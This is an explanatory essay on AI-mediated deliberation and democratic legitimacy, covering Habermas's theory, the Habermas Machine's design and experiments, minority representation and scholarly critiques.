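# AI-Mediated Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy: The Habermas Machine

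## Legitimacy through discussion and the difficulty of scale

AI-mediated deliberation uses artificial intelligence to help people who disagree reach a shared statement or decision. Participants write down their views, and an AI system uses all of them to draft a text that the whole group might accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in the journal *Science* in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher who argued that laws get their authority from public discussion among the people who live under them. The system writes its drafts with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it write text of its own.

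Deliberation is discussion in which people give, test and answer reasons before making a decision. People who have deliberated usually claim more legitimacy for their conclusion than people who have only voted. It is an open question whether they can still claim this when a language model has written the statement they agree to.

The answer depends on which of two kinds of legitimacy is meant. Normative legitimacy is a decision's actual right to bind people, whatever they think of it. Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people accept a decision, or the process behind it, as rightful. People can accept a rigged decision or reject a fair one, so neither kind guarantees the other, and surveys measure only the perceived kind. Habermas thought that law needs both. It has to work in fact and be justified, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces the tension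 between these demands through his legal theory. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he saw legitimacy as nothing but citizens' motiveless acquiescence in what an administration decides. An opinion survey could settle the standing of an AI-drafted agreement if Luhmann was right, but not if Habermas was.

### Habermas's two principles

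A bill now before the UK Parliament would lower the voting age from 18 to 16 for all UK elections, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026). What would make it legitimate to impose such a law on people who oppose it?

Habermas's most general answer is the discourse principle, which he finalized in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). Under this principle, the only valid norms of action are those "to which all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse". He uses "discourse" to mean argument aimed at a consensus based on reasons. Its rules are that anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and voice their own needs, and that nobody may use coercion to stop them, so that only the better argument influences the participants.

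For legislation, Habermas gives a narrower version, the democratic principle, which refers to citizens rather than everyone affected. It holds that a statute is legitimate only if all citizens can assent to it in a lawmaking process that works through discussion and is itself set up by law. Citizens can offer many kinds of reasons. On the voting age, they could argue about fairness (17-year-olds in some countries pay tax), about what sort of political community they want to be, or about whether turnout would rise. Habermas also allows fair compromises, which makes consensus, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "a messy and imperfect affair".

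Both principles concern what people *could* or *can* accept, and nobody can assemble an entire citizenry and wait for unanimity. In practice, the procedure has to substitute for the agreement. A decision that came out of the right kind of discussion is presumed reasonable, but it stays open to challenge afterwards. The quality of the discussion therefore matters a great deal.

The principles rest on a distinction between communicative action, which is speech aimed at mutual understanding, and strategic action, which aims at getting one's way. Habermas argues that anyone who speaks in earnest vouches that the statement is true, that it is right by norms the listener can share, and that the speaker means it. If a campaigner declares 16-year-olds ready to vote, a listener can therefore ask whether there is evidence of their maturity, whether readiness is the right standard when nobody applies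 it to the old, and whether the campaigner would still say so if the young voted for the other side. A party strategist might say the same thing purely to win seats, and no counter-argument would then make any difference.

Habermas went further and claimed that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most commentators think his argument fails, though some defend the distinction between the two uses on other grounds. Critics also point out that people can act strategically without being selfish, and that people acting strategically can cooperate stably. The theory of legitimacy can probably survive these objections, because it only needs to distinguish agreement based on reasons both sides accept from agreement based on what each side gets.

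Discussion among citizens must also reach the state. Habermas divides public life into a formal sphere of parliaments, courts and agencies, which make decisions, and an informal sphere of associations, campaigns and media, where people argue without a set agenda. When citizens reach an understanding in the informal sphere, they generate what he calls communicative power. That power should pass through "sluices" into the formal institutions, where parliament should turn it into law that directs the administration. If officials instead decide first and then induce the public to comply, the result has no legitimacy on his account.

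This account faces serious objections. The political theorist William Scheuerman argues that Habermas never explains through which institutions informal discussion influences the state. Much of the practical work on deliberation since then amounts to proposals for filling this gap. William Riker and others of his school regard the idea of a law in the equal interest of all as an illusion, an objection that would refute the whole theory if correct.

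### One reform by three routes

Votes at 16 have come up by bargain, by poll and by discussion, in three different countries.

After Austria's 2006 election, the Social Democrats and the People's Party formed a coalition and agreed on a package of electoral reforms (Zeglovits, 2026, *Voting at 16*). Commentators read it as a trade in which the Social Democrats got the lower voting age and the People's Party got postal voting. Democratic Audit's *What happens when the voting age is lowered to 16* (2020) gives the same account. At the time, most voters did not support votes at 16, and even 14- to 17-year-olds were evenly split.

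The commentators read this as strategic action, because neither party had to persuade the other of anything. The law may still have been legitimate. Habermas allows bargaining under fair rules, and Zeglovits remarks that women might still be waiting for the vote if a majority of men had had to approve first. The reform also turned out fairly well, with higher turnout among 16- and 17-year-olds than among first-time voters aged 18 to 20. That is a good reason to support votes at 16 today, but it was not yet an established result when the parties made their deal.

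A poll gives a different kind of backing. *Votes at 16* (Bowles, 2025) reports that the firm Merlin Strategy asked 500 British 16- and 17-year-olds about the change in July 2025, and that 51% were in favour and 49% against. That majority would have been weak support for the government to cite. Ipsos MORI once put the same reform to the public in two forms over the same three days. "Reducing the voting age from 18 to 16" had 37% support, while "giving 16-17 year olds the right to vote" had 52% (Britain Elects, 2020). A majority that depends on the phrasing suggests that many respondents had not yet formed a view. Habermas's objection to adding up preferences applies even to a perfectly worded poll, because it treats opinions as fixed and leaves no room for an argument to change them.

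Ireland discussed lowering the voting age at its Convention on the Constitution, which consisted of 66 citizens, 33 parliamentarians and an independent chairman. A polling company had picked the citizens at random from the electoral register and balanced them by age, sex, region and class. Over a weekend in January 2013, the members heard a political scientist present both sides, listened to advocacy groups, argued at small tables and reported back to the full meeting. Supporters cited turnout, voter registration through schools, and the rights 17-year-olds already had. Opponents did not want to "adultify" children and doubted that the change would solve anything. The members then voted 52% to 47% for a lower voting age. In one Irish opinion poll at the time, 30% were in favour and 56% against.

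The government had asked them about 17. Some tables argued that 16 made more sense, and when the members voted on the detail, 48% preferred 16 and 39% preferred 17. Survey respondents cannot propose another option in this way, since the pollster has already fixed the choices.

Suppose an opponent of votes at 16 asks why the result should bind them. An Austrian minister could have pointed to a deal, and a British one to a percentage. The Irish members could reply that they had heard the opponent's objections, and could explain what they made of them. That answer is better by Habermas's standard, but it has weaknesses. A five-point margin is far from consensus, and a ballot at the end cannot show how many people changed their minds. A sample from the electoral register also contains nobody under 18. The chairman acknowledged that young people had no direct representation, so those most affected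 by the reform could be heard only from outside the membership. The Convention could also only recommend a referendum. A later Irish assembly backed a lower voting age with 80% in favour, according to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2019). The two bodies agreed on the direction of reform but differed greatly in their level of support.

### Equality, participation and deliberation

That later body was a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to be representative, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The Convention was a hybrid, because a third of its members were politicians. Assemblies are one possible way to provide the missing link between public discussion and the state, but their obvious weakness is that only a few people can take part.

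James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, calls the underlying difficulty a trilemma among three values, which he defines in *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011). Political equality means that a process counts everyone's views equally. Participation means ordinary citizens acting to influence politics or policy, and for the trilemma it has to involve most of the population. Deliberation means weighing reasons in shared discussion, with decent information and a fair balance of views. He argues that familiar institutions can deliver any two of these values but not all three.

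A mass vote gives up deliberation. One amendment to the British bill, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), would require a referendum on votes at 16 within two years. Everyone with a vote could take part and every vote would weigh the same. But a single vote among millions almost never decides anything, so an individual has little incentive to study the question, a predicament that economists call rational ignorance. (The amendment leaves it to later regulations to say who could vote, which in this case is half the argument.)

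An open online forum does not achieve equality. Anyone can join and argue at length, but the people who take part are those who care most or whom somebody has organised. When Barack Obama's transition team invited the public to submit and rank priorities online, during two wars and an economic crisis, legalising marijuana and online gambling ranked highest. A forum on the voting age would presumably attract few people besides youth organisations and their most determined opponents.

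The deliberative poll, Fishkin's own invention, gives up mass participation. A random sample answers a questionnaire, receives briefing materials vetted by an advisory committee of rival interests, and spends a weekend in moderated small groups and in sessions with competing experts. Participants then answer the same questionnaire again, in confidence. The moderators do not push for agreement, because groups that have to reach a joint verdict tend to drift towards extremes. Opinions often move a long way. *Cristina Lafont’s Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (Fishkin, 2020) describes a 2011 Japanese poll in which support for privatising pensions fell from 69% to 29%. The result estimates what the wider public would think if it had the chance to deliberate.

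The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that gap rules out giving such bodies real power. A Japanese citizen who favoured privatisation and did not take part would have to defer blindly to strangers who had changed their minds. Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind, since the organisers can publish the reasons for the shift. He adds that a government has to follow some version of public opinion, and has no reason to prefer the one people held before they had considered the matter. This seems right as advice to governments. It is a weaker answer to the citizen who was left out, who can read the reasons but never had the chance to contest them, because Habermas's principles require the agreement of everyone affected.

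Fishkin thinks the trilemma could be overcome. With the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, he proposed a Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay every citizen to attend a local gathering of about 500 people and talk in groups of a dozen or so. Critics called it utopian because of the cost. Moving the discussions online would save much of the money, but hundreds of thousands of small groups would still need moderators. Fishkin's colleagues at Stanford have therefore built an automated moderator and used it in deliberative polls, including one in Tokyo on solar energy.

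Besides a moderator to keep order, a discussion needs someone to read what people have said and work out what they could all accept, which is arguably the harder job at scale. Earlier software avoided that job. On platforms such as Pol.is, participants vote on one another's short statements and the program groups participants by their voting patterns. Thousands can take part, but the software makes little use of the reasons behind their votes. A language model can process those reasons in whatever words people choose. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a possible way through the trilemma. The team has a stake in the matter because it includes developers of the Habermas Machine, but the approach has clear attractions. A 16-year-old's paragraph on the voting age could count under the same rule as a minister's, and everyone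 could criticise the resulting draft. The machine also writes a draft in seconds, whereas human mediators needed several minutes even for the small groups in DeepMind's experiments.

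## How the Habermas Machine works and what its experiments found

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that uses caucus mediation, in which each participant deals privately with the mediator and not with the others. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 participants in the UK on political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

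### One round of mediation

A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on each question. Members first rate how much they agree with a one-line position on it, then have five minutes to write their opinion in private. Tessler and colleagues allowed 10 to 200 words, and people wrote 65 on average, usually giving a position and some reasons for it.

A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes all the opinions and writes 16 candidates for a group statement, which is meant to express the group's common ground. A much smaller model, the personalised reward model, then predicts how each member would rate each candidate. This model is the same for every member and is "personalised" only in that it bases each score on one member's opinion and one candidate.

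To train the model that predicts each person's preferences, the researchers had earlier participants rank statements and broke the rankings down into pairs. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning choices between pairs into scores. If a person's predicted scores for two statements are x and y, the probability that they prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(y − x)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for the first gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

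The machine turns each member's predicted scores into a ranking and runs a simulated election with those rankings, using a voting rule called the Schulze method. It repeats the procedure to get several winners, normally four, and shows them to the group. The members then rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real rankings. The participants therefore vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated election, and they never see the losing ones.

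Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements in the same way. The members rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised winner. After the last question of the session, they again rate their agreement with the one-line positions.

The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* describes one such session, on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mostly opposed it, and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. The revised statement was similar, and four of the five participants ended up opposed to fining people who do not vote. The mediator can evidently introduce its own ideas, although the participants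 then have a chance to object.

### Rankings or scores

The machine had a predecessor that chose between statements differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had a reward model predict how much each person would agree with each candidate. But they combined the predicted scores directly, without converting them into rankings. For scores u₁ to uₙ, their formula for the welfare of the group was

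W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows without limit it approaches the lowest score in the group, so that only the most dissatisfied person counts. (At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, they used the nth root of the product of the scores.)

Suppose five people are discussing the voting age. Statement A is that it should be lowered to 16 for every election, B that it should be lowered to 16 for local elections only, and C that it should stay at 18. Three people rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A. Everyone scores their first choice 7, their second 6 and their third 1.

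| Statement | Score from each of the three | Score from each of the two | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 16 for all elections | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B: 16 for local elections | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: keep 18 | 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 1 |

B wins on scores, with the highest average and the highest minimum, and it would also win at any value of α in between. But A wins on rankings, because it beats both B and C by three votes to two.

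The Schulze method would therefore choose A. It compares candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other one wins outright. Sometimes no candidate does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, rates each chain by its narrowest victory, and picks the candidate with the strongest chains against its rivals. The designers liked the method partly because near-identical candidates cannot split the vote, which matters when a language model has written 16 drafts that may differ by only a few words.

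In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues give two reasons for preferring rankings to scores. Scores assume that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which is questionable, and they reward people who exaggerate. In the example, if A's three supporters pretended to hate B and gave it a 1, B's average would drop to 3 and A would win. Rankings remove that temptation, but they also lose the information that everybody would have been nearly as happy with B as with their own favourite, which matters for a machine that is supposed to find common ground. Each rule reflects a view of fairness. The Schulze method gives each person's comparisons equal weight, while the score-based rules also take account of how much the losers mind.

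It is unclear how often the choice between scores and rankings matters in practice. Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements selected by the average, the product and the minimum of the predicted scores, and found no reliable difference. But all three rules use scores and choose B in the example, and the experiment did not compare them with a rule that uses rankings.

Having some selection step does seem to matter. When the 2024 team removed parts of the machine one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The earlier study also showed that the statements depend on what each group has written. The researchers sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone, and those members agreed with the result 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, though they rated its quality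 about the same.

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and were promised a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. In each round, the other five members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

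These mediators were well-motivated amateurs, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. The experiment also had no critique phase, in which a mediator would learn what a first draft had got wrong. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical. They also judged them better at capturing the majority view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, so the detailed results do not really support the claim in the paper's opening summary that the machine also had an advantage in "perceived fairness".

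The evidence that critiques help is stronger. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of final choices. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everybody wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques explained at least part of the preference.

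### Did people come to agree?

The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60, and an even split scores 0. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

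An average gain of eight points is modest. When one person in a group of five changes sides and turns a 3–2 split into 4–1, the index rises by 40 points, so the average gain is what we would see if this happened in one group out of five and nothing changed in the rest. Consistent with this, participants said their view had not changed in 60% of cases and had moved closer to the group's in 30%. Being on the same side is also a weak form of agreement, since two people can both favour lowering the voting age to 16 for entirely different reasons.

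The researchers tested whether the groups would have converged anyway once members knew what the others thought. In 75 more groups, members read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and their agreement did not change. This is good evidence that the statements had an effect beyond that of exposure to other opinions.

None of the experiments included a live discussion, and people in the comparison groups could not reply to each other, ask questions or write critiques, so the results do not show that the machine works better than a conversation. The effect also does not seem to require an AI. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, and they suggest that caucus mediation itself may be responsible. If so, the machine's main advantage over human mediators is that it is faster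 and cheaper.

The participants in all of these discussions were paid volunteers whose statements would not become policy, so they had little reason to hold out for a better deal or misstate their opinions. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues treat both strategic behaviour and real political stakes as open problems.

### Majorities and minorities

A mediator could win approval from most of a group by telling the majority what it wants to hear. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues measured where each text stood on the question. They used a program that converts text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. They converted a plain "yes" answer and a plain "no" answer, drew a line between the two, and recorded where each opinion and group statement fell on it.

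They then treated the position of each group statement as a weighted average of the minority's and the majority's positions. With a minority weight of w, the model is

statement = w × minority + (1 − w) × majority.

If the minority's weight, w, is 0, the statement matches the majority's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly their share. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because minorities objected to first drafts that leaned towards the majority, and the revisions moved some way towards the minority's views.

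This result is encouraging but limited. The position on the line correlates with people's own ratings at 0.64, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation in them. It also captures only how far a statement leans towards yes or no, so a statement could sit at the right point on the line and still leave out the minority's best argument.

Opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, even though the text gave the minority extra weight. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups who saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, so repeated exposure alone probably does not explain the drift.

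The simulated election also gives people an equal say only if the reward model predicts everyone's preferences equally well. If it is less accurate for some people, perhaps because they write in non-standard English, their simulated votes will be wrong more often. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that people over 65 were underrepresented in the training data.

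Other language models may not treat minorities as well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines several models' summaries of large collections of opinions. All the models represented minority opinions less well than other opinions, and the average gap was 34 times what random samples of opinions would produce. This gap can't be compared directly with the weights of 0.29 and 0.36, but it is a reason not to assume that an ordinary chatbot asked for a summary would match the Habermas Machine.

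*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts the machine with Generative Social Choice, which builds protection for minorities into its method by producing a set of statements instead of one. If there are k statements for n people, any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views is guaranteed representation in the set. In the voting-age example, three statements would be enough to protect the two people who want to keep 18. The Habermas Machine offers no such guarantee, and its fairness to minorities is an average over the groups that the researchers happened to test. But Generative Social Choice leaves the group to choose between the statements.

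### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a more representative group, the researchers had the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, select 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. These people took part in three weekly one-hour online sessions in small groups in the spring of 2023. Every group considered the same nine questions.

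Agreement within groups rose here too. On five of the nine questions, opinion also moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support also appeared to grow for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, though the evidence for these shifts was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change.

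Groups that never had contact with each other might shift the same way because the same arguments persuaded them, or because the same language model wrote all their drafts. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned further towards "yes" moved further in that direction, and found no significant relationship. But the estimate was positive and the sample was small, so the test cannot rule out a modest influence from the model.

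The word "assembly" also slightly overstates what this was. Unlike Ireland's Convention, it had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase. The machine does not check facts, so if a group shares a false belief about prisons, the statement may well repeat it.

### Newer models and later tests

Both parts of the machine are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022 that has long been superseded. A newer model would not necessarily have done better without special training. According to the *habermas machine* explainer, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger and more recent model, to predict how participants would rank statements, and it did significantly worse than their small reward model. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old too, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current systems could do.

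Nobody appears to have replicated the 2024 experiments independently, although several groups have tried to improve on the machine's design. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, describe a program that composes a statement piece by piece, keeping the partial drafts that best suit whichever participant is least satisfied so far. In the voting-age example, this sort of method would look for B.

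Blair and Larson scored each statement by its perplexity for the person it served worst. Perplexity here measures how surprising a statement would be as an expression of a given person's opinion, so lower is better. Their best method averaged 2.87, compared with 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine built on a newer model and 15.69 for the original. These gaps probably overstate the new method's advantage, because it searches for statements that do well on the same measure used to judge them. The test also covered only three questions, and no human rated the statements. Blair and Larson advise treating such statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

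*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limitation, the amount of attention deliberation demands from participants. A machine can read a thousand opinions in moments, but people still have to write, read and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf.

The closest thing to a new test with human participants also comes from Google DeepMind, and it adds live discussion and real money, which the 2024 experiments lacked. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed by text chat how to divide donations between charities. They had $7,200 to give away, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where it went. In the larger of two studies, each group held one five-minute discussion without help and two with an AI facilitator, which either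 summarised what people had said or asked questions when the discussion seemed to be going wrong.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they had little room to, since the typical group reached the maximum agreement score after discussion. The task was also very different from drafting a statement on a divisive political question, and the study had no human facilitators for comparison. For these reasons, it does not overturn the 2024 results, but it shows that an AI can influence a group's decision without affecting how much its members agree. With one of the facilitators, the share going to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in discussions without a facilitator. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals, giving them more weight. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it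 included everyone, although it did not make their contributions more equal.

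## Whether an AI-drafted agreement counts as deliberation

Defenders of AI mediation usually begin by pointing out that ordinary deliberation is slow and involves few people. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donor kidneys. Many people thought the old formula was unfair, and it took experts, patients and advocates 20 years and several rounds of consultation to arrive at a new one, which won wide praise.

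Tessler and colleagues believe that a mediator like the Habermas Machine could speed this up while easing all three sides of Fishkin's trilemma. It could help equality because every opinion passes through the same explicit voting rule, which the designers could alter to give minorities more weight. The software could also show participants its predictions of their preferences and let them correct mistakes. It could help participation because a human mediator can compete with the machine in a group of five, but no human could combine a thousand opinions. For quality, they mainly propose adding assistants that supply vetted information or help people put their views into words, and they warn that this one-to-one coaching carries a risk of manipulation.

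The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?* (2024), answers the question in her title with "a qualified yes". She treats deliberation and mass participation as equally important conditions of democratic legitimacy, and looks at how France tried to combine them in its 2019 Great National Debate, a two-month exercise for millions of citizens that used little technology. To combine the two, she would give up the ideal of everybody taking part in one deliberation and accept an approximation, such as massive online deliberation or many small assemblies with rotating members. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), quotes this passage as a warning, and thinks the Habermas Machine would lower the standard much further.

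### A thousand residents at a hundred tables

The machine was built for groups of five. To let 1,000 residents deliberate through it, Tessler and colleagues would divide them among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, then treat the statements from every ten tables as if they were ten people's opinions and draft a statement for that cluster. It would do the same with the ten cluster statements to produce one statement for everybody. The process would produce 111 statements in total, each drawn from only ten texts.

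The layers exist so that people can check them. Tessler and colleagues admit that it is already hard to evaluate a summary of 1,000 opinions, since a reader can't easily tell whether the model invented some of them. Opinions averaged 65 words in the 2024 experiments, so 1,000 of them would run to 65,000 words. With the tables, a suspicious resident could compare their own table's statement with the ten opinions behind it, their cluster's statement with ten table statements, and the final statement with ten cluster statements. If the statements stayed at around 126 words, the resident would read about 3,200 words of source material. If one resident per table did this, together they would check the whole structure.

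But every layer also discards something, which can distort the result. If each statement simply took the side that most of its ten sources took, a proposal would need the support of six of the ten clusters, six of the ten tables in each of those clusters, and six of the ten residents at each of those tables. So 216 of the 1,000 residents could carry it if they sat at the right tables, while a minority of 300 spread evenly, three to a table, would lose at every table. The Habermas Machine does not simply follow the majority, and its first statements in the 2024 experiments gave minorities about their fair share of weight. It is unknown whether minorities would keep that share through three layers of drafting, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs testing.

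They also worry that a machine seeking approval from a very large group would write something short and bland. *Habermolt*, the paper on the platform for AI representatives, offers some evidence of this from a comparison of ten ways to produce a single statement in each of ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. The statements that won under the Schulze method were the most representative, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on them. A single prompt that asked for specifics raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9 but produced less representative statements. AI agents wrote all the opinions, so human groups might differ, but the trade-off makes sense because naming a budget or a deadline gives people something to object to.

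Any AI mediator working at this scale, including one that summarises live discussions, produces summaries that are hard to check. Human-run assemblies mostly avoid this problem by staying small.

### The role of agreement

The designers named their machine after Habermas because they understood him to have proposed that when rational people deliberate in ideal conditions, "agreement will emerge in the public sphere". Palomo Hernández thinks they misread him. In a 2022 essay Habermas called consensus "unattainable". On Palomo Hernández's reading, people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it. Someone who argues about the voting age with no willingness to be persuaded is acting strategically, but two people who argue in good faith and still disagree have deliberated properly. He objects that the Habermas Machine has failed if it does not produce an agreement, and that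 it treats the agreement as final, whereas for Habermas any outcome may be mistaken and has to stay open to challenge.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is friendlier to the project. He thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but he too has concerns about the kind of agreement such a machine generates, its moral inclusivity, and its implicit idea of rationality.

Habermas sided with the critics. In April 2025 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that he had distanced himself from the machine, which DeepMind had named without his approval. (The article's English translation, "Habermas vs. Google. Not in His Name", is available through the European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025).) According to a blog post on the article, *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), he argued that the researchers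 had misunderstood his theory and said that they were apparently using his name for promotion. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service, although the 2026 paper kept it for the existing system. Habermas was the best authority on what he had meant, but the designers could have misread him and still built something useful for deliberation.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues take a looser view of common ground than critics attribute to them. They define it as whatever participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, and a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Such a statement might set the agenda for a later discussion or a vote. The paper also describes the machine's statements as non-binding proposals that people can criticise or reject.

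This largely answers the claim that the machine has to end in agreement. In the earlier example of five people divided over the voting age, all five could endorse a statement that three want 16, two want 18, and everyone could live with 16 for local elections. But the 2024 machine mostly wrote statements of shared belief, beginning with "we". It learned from participants' ratings and rankings, and people may well prefer a text that expresses their own view to an accurate account of a dispute. Designers who want the machine to record disagreements would probably have to train it to do so.

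Any human-run body that has to produce a joint text faces the same pressure. Fishkin's deliberative polls and Ireland's Convention avoided it by ending with a questionnaire or a vote.

Palomo Hernández also objects to how the experiments set the agenda. A language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, which ranged from horoscopes to corporate taxes, and the designers then removed any question they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. He argues that in a democracy nothing should be immune to challenge, including the procedure. He concedes that this was a feature of the experiments and that participants could instead choose the questions themselves. Governments often set the question for human-run assemblies too, although Ireland's Convention managed to widen its agenda.

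### The exchange of reasons

Participants in the 2024 experiments never answered one another. Palomo Hernández holds that a process without any argument between participants is not deliberative. He says that people who changed their minds did so in response to a potential agreement the machine had shown them, rather than to arguments from fellow citizens.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who researches the ethics of technology, makes a related complaint in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines people isolated in pods, developing policy by interacting only with the machine. He argues that deliberation also involves trust, empathy and mutual respect, and the experiments did not measure how participants' attitudes towards each other changed.

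Tessler and colleagues accept that caucus mediation loses much of this, but they also see advantages. People may speak more frankly when nobody else will judge them, and participants frequently reported learning about other viewpoints. A group statement may also include one person's argument, which the other four can then criticise.

Participants still lose the chance to question each other directly. Suppose a statement claims that people who first vote at 16 keep the habit for life. In a conversation, a sceptic could ask the person who made the claim for evidence. Here the sceptic can only object to a text that nobody in particular has asserted, and the only reply is another draft. When the machine adds an idea of its own, as it did in the session on compulsory voting, nobody in the group has ever argued for it. This second problem arises with any AI mediator that drafts in the group's name.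 The lack of direct replies is a problem only for caucus mediation, and it would be just as real if a human mediator carried the messages.

Opinions converged in the 2024 experiments, but the experiments do not distinguish between the two sides' explanations. The group statements may have made opposing reasons easier to understand, or people may have deferred to a text because it was presented as the group's, which would not be persuasion by reasons.

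Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because it selects the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. That was true of the 2022 system, but the 2024 machine uses rankings. His underlying worry still applies, because both methods take people's preferences as inputs and select the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should give people a chance to reconsider what they want. Participants can do some of that while writing a critique, but they have to do it alone.

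A more recent experiment, also from Google DeepMind, suggests a way to use AI while still having people talk to each other. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 people in the US discuss a policy by text chat in 391 groups of three. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them work out what they believed, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. The researchers told it to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Other participants answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

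Li and colleagues then used an index based on Habermas's discourse ethics to score how well participants gave reasons, respected counterarguments and tried to build consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than those who had written alone. This is a small to moderate effect, with about 62% of the chatbot groups scoring above the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit was concentrated in groups with members on both sides of the issue, where the gap between chatbot and video rose to 0.38. In the 88 groups without opposing views, discussion quality was similar after all three kinds of preparation.

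The language model that ran the chatbot also graded the messages. Its grades were consistent with another model's and with a human check, but the human check covered only 108 messages. There is little sign that the chatbot steered people. Total opinion change was nearly the same in all three conditions, though more of the change among the chatbot's users came before the discussion began.

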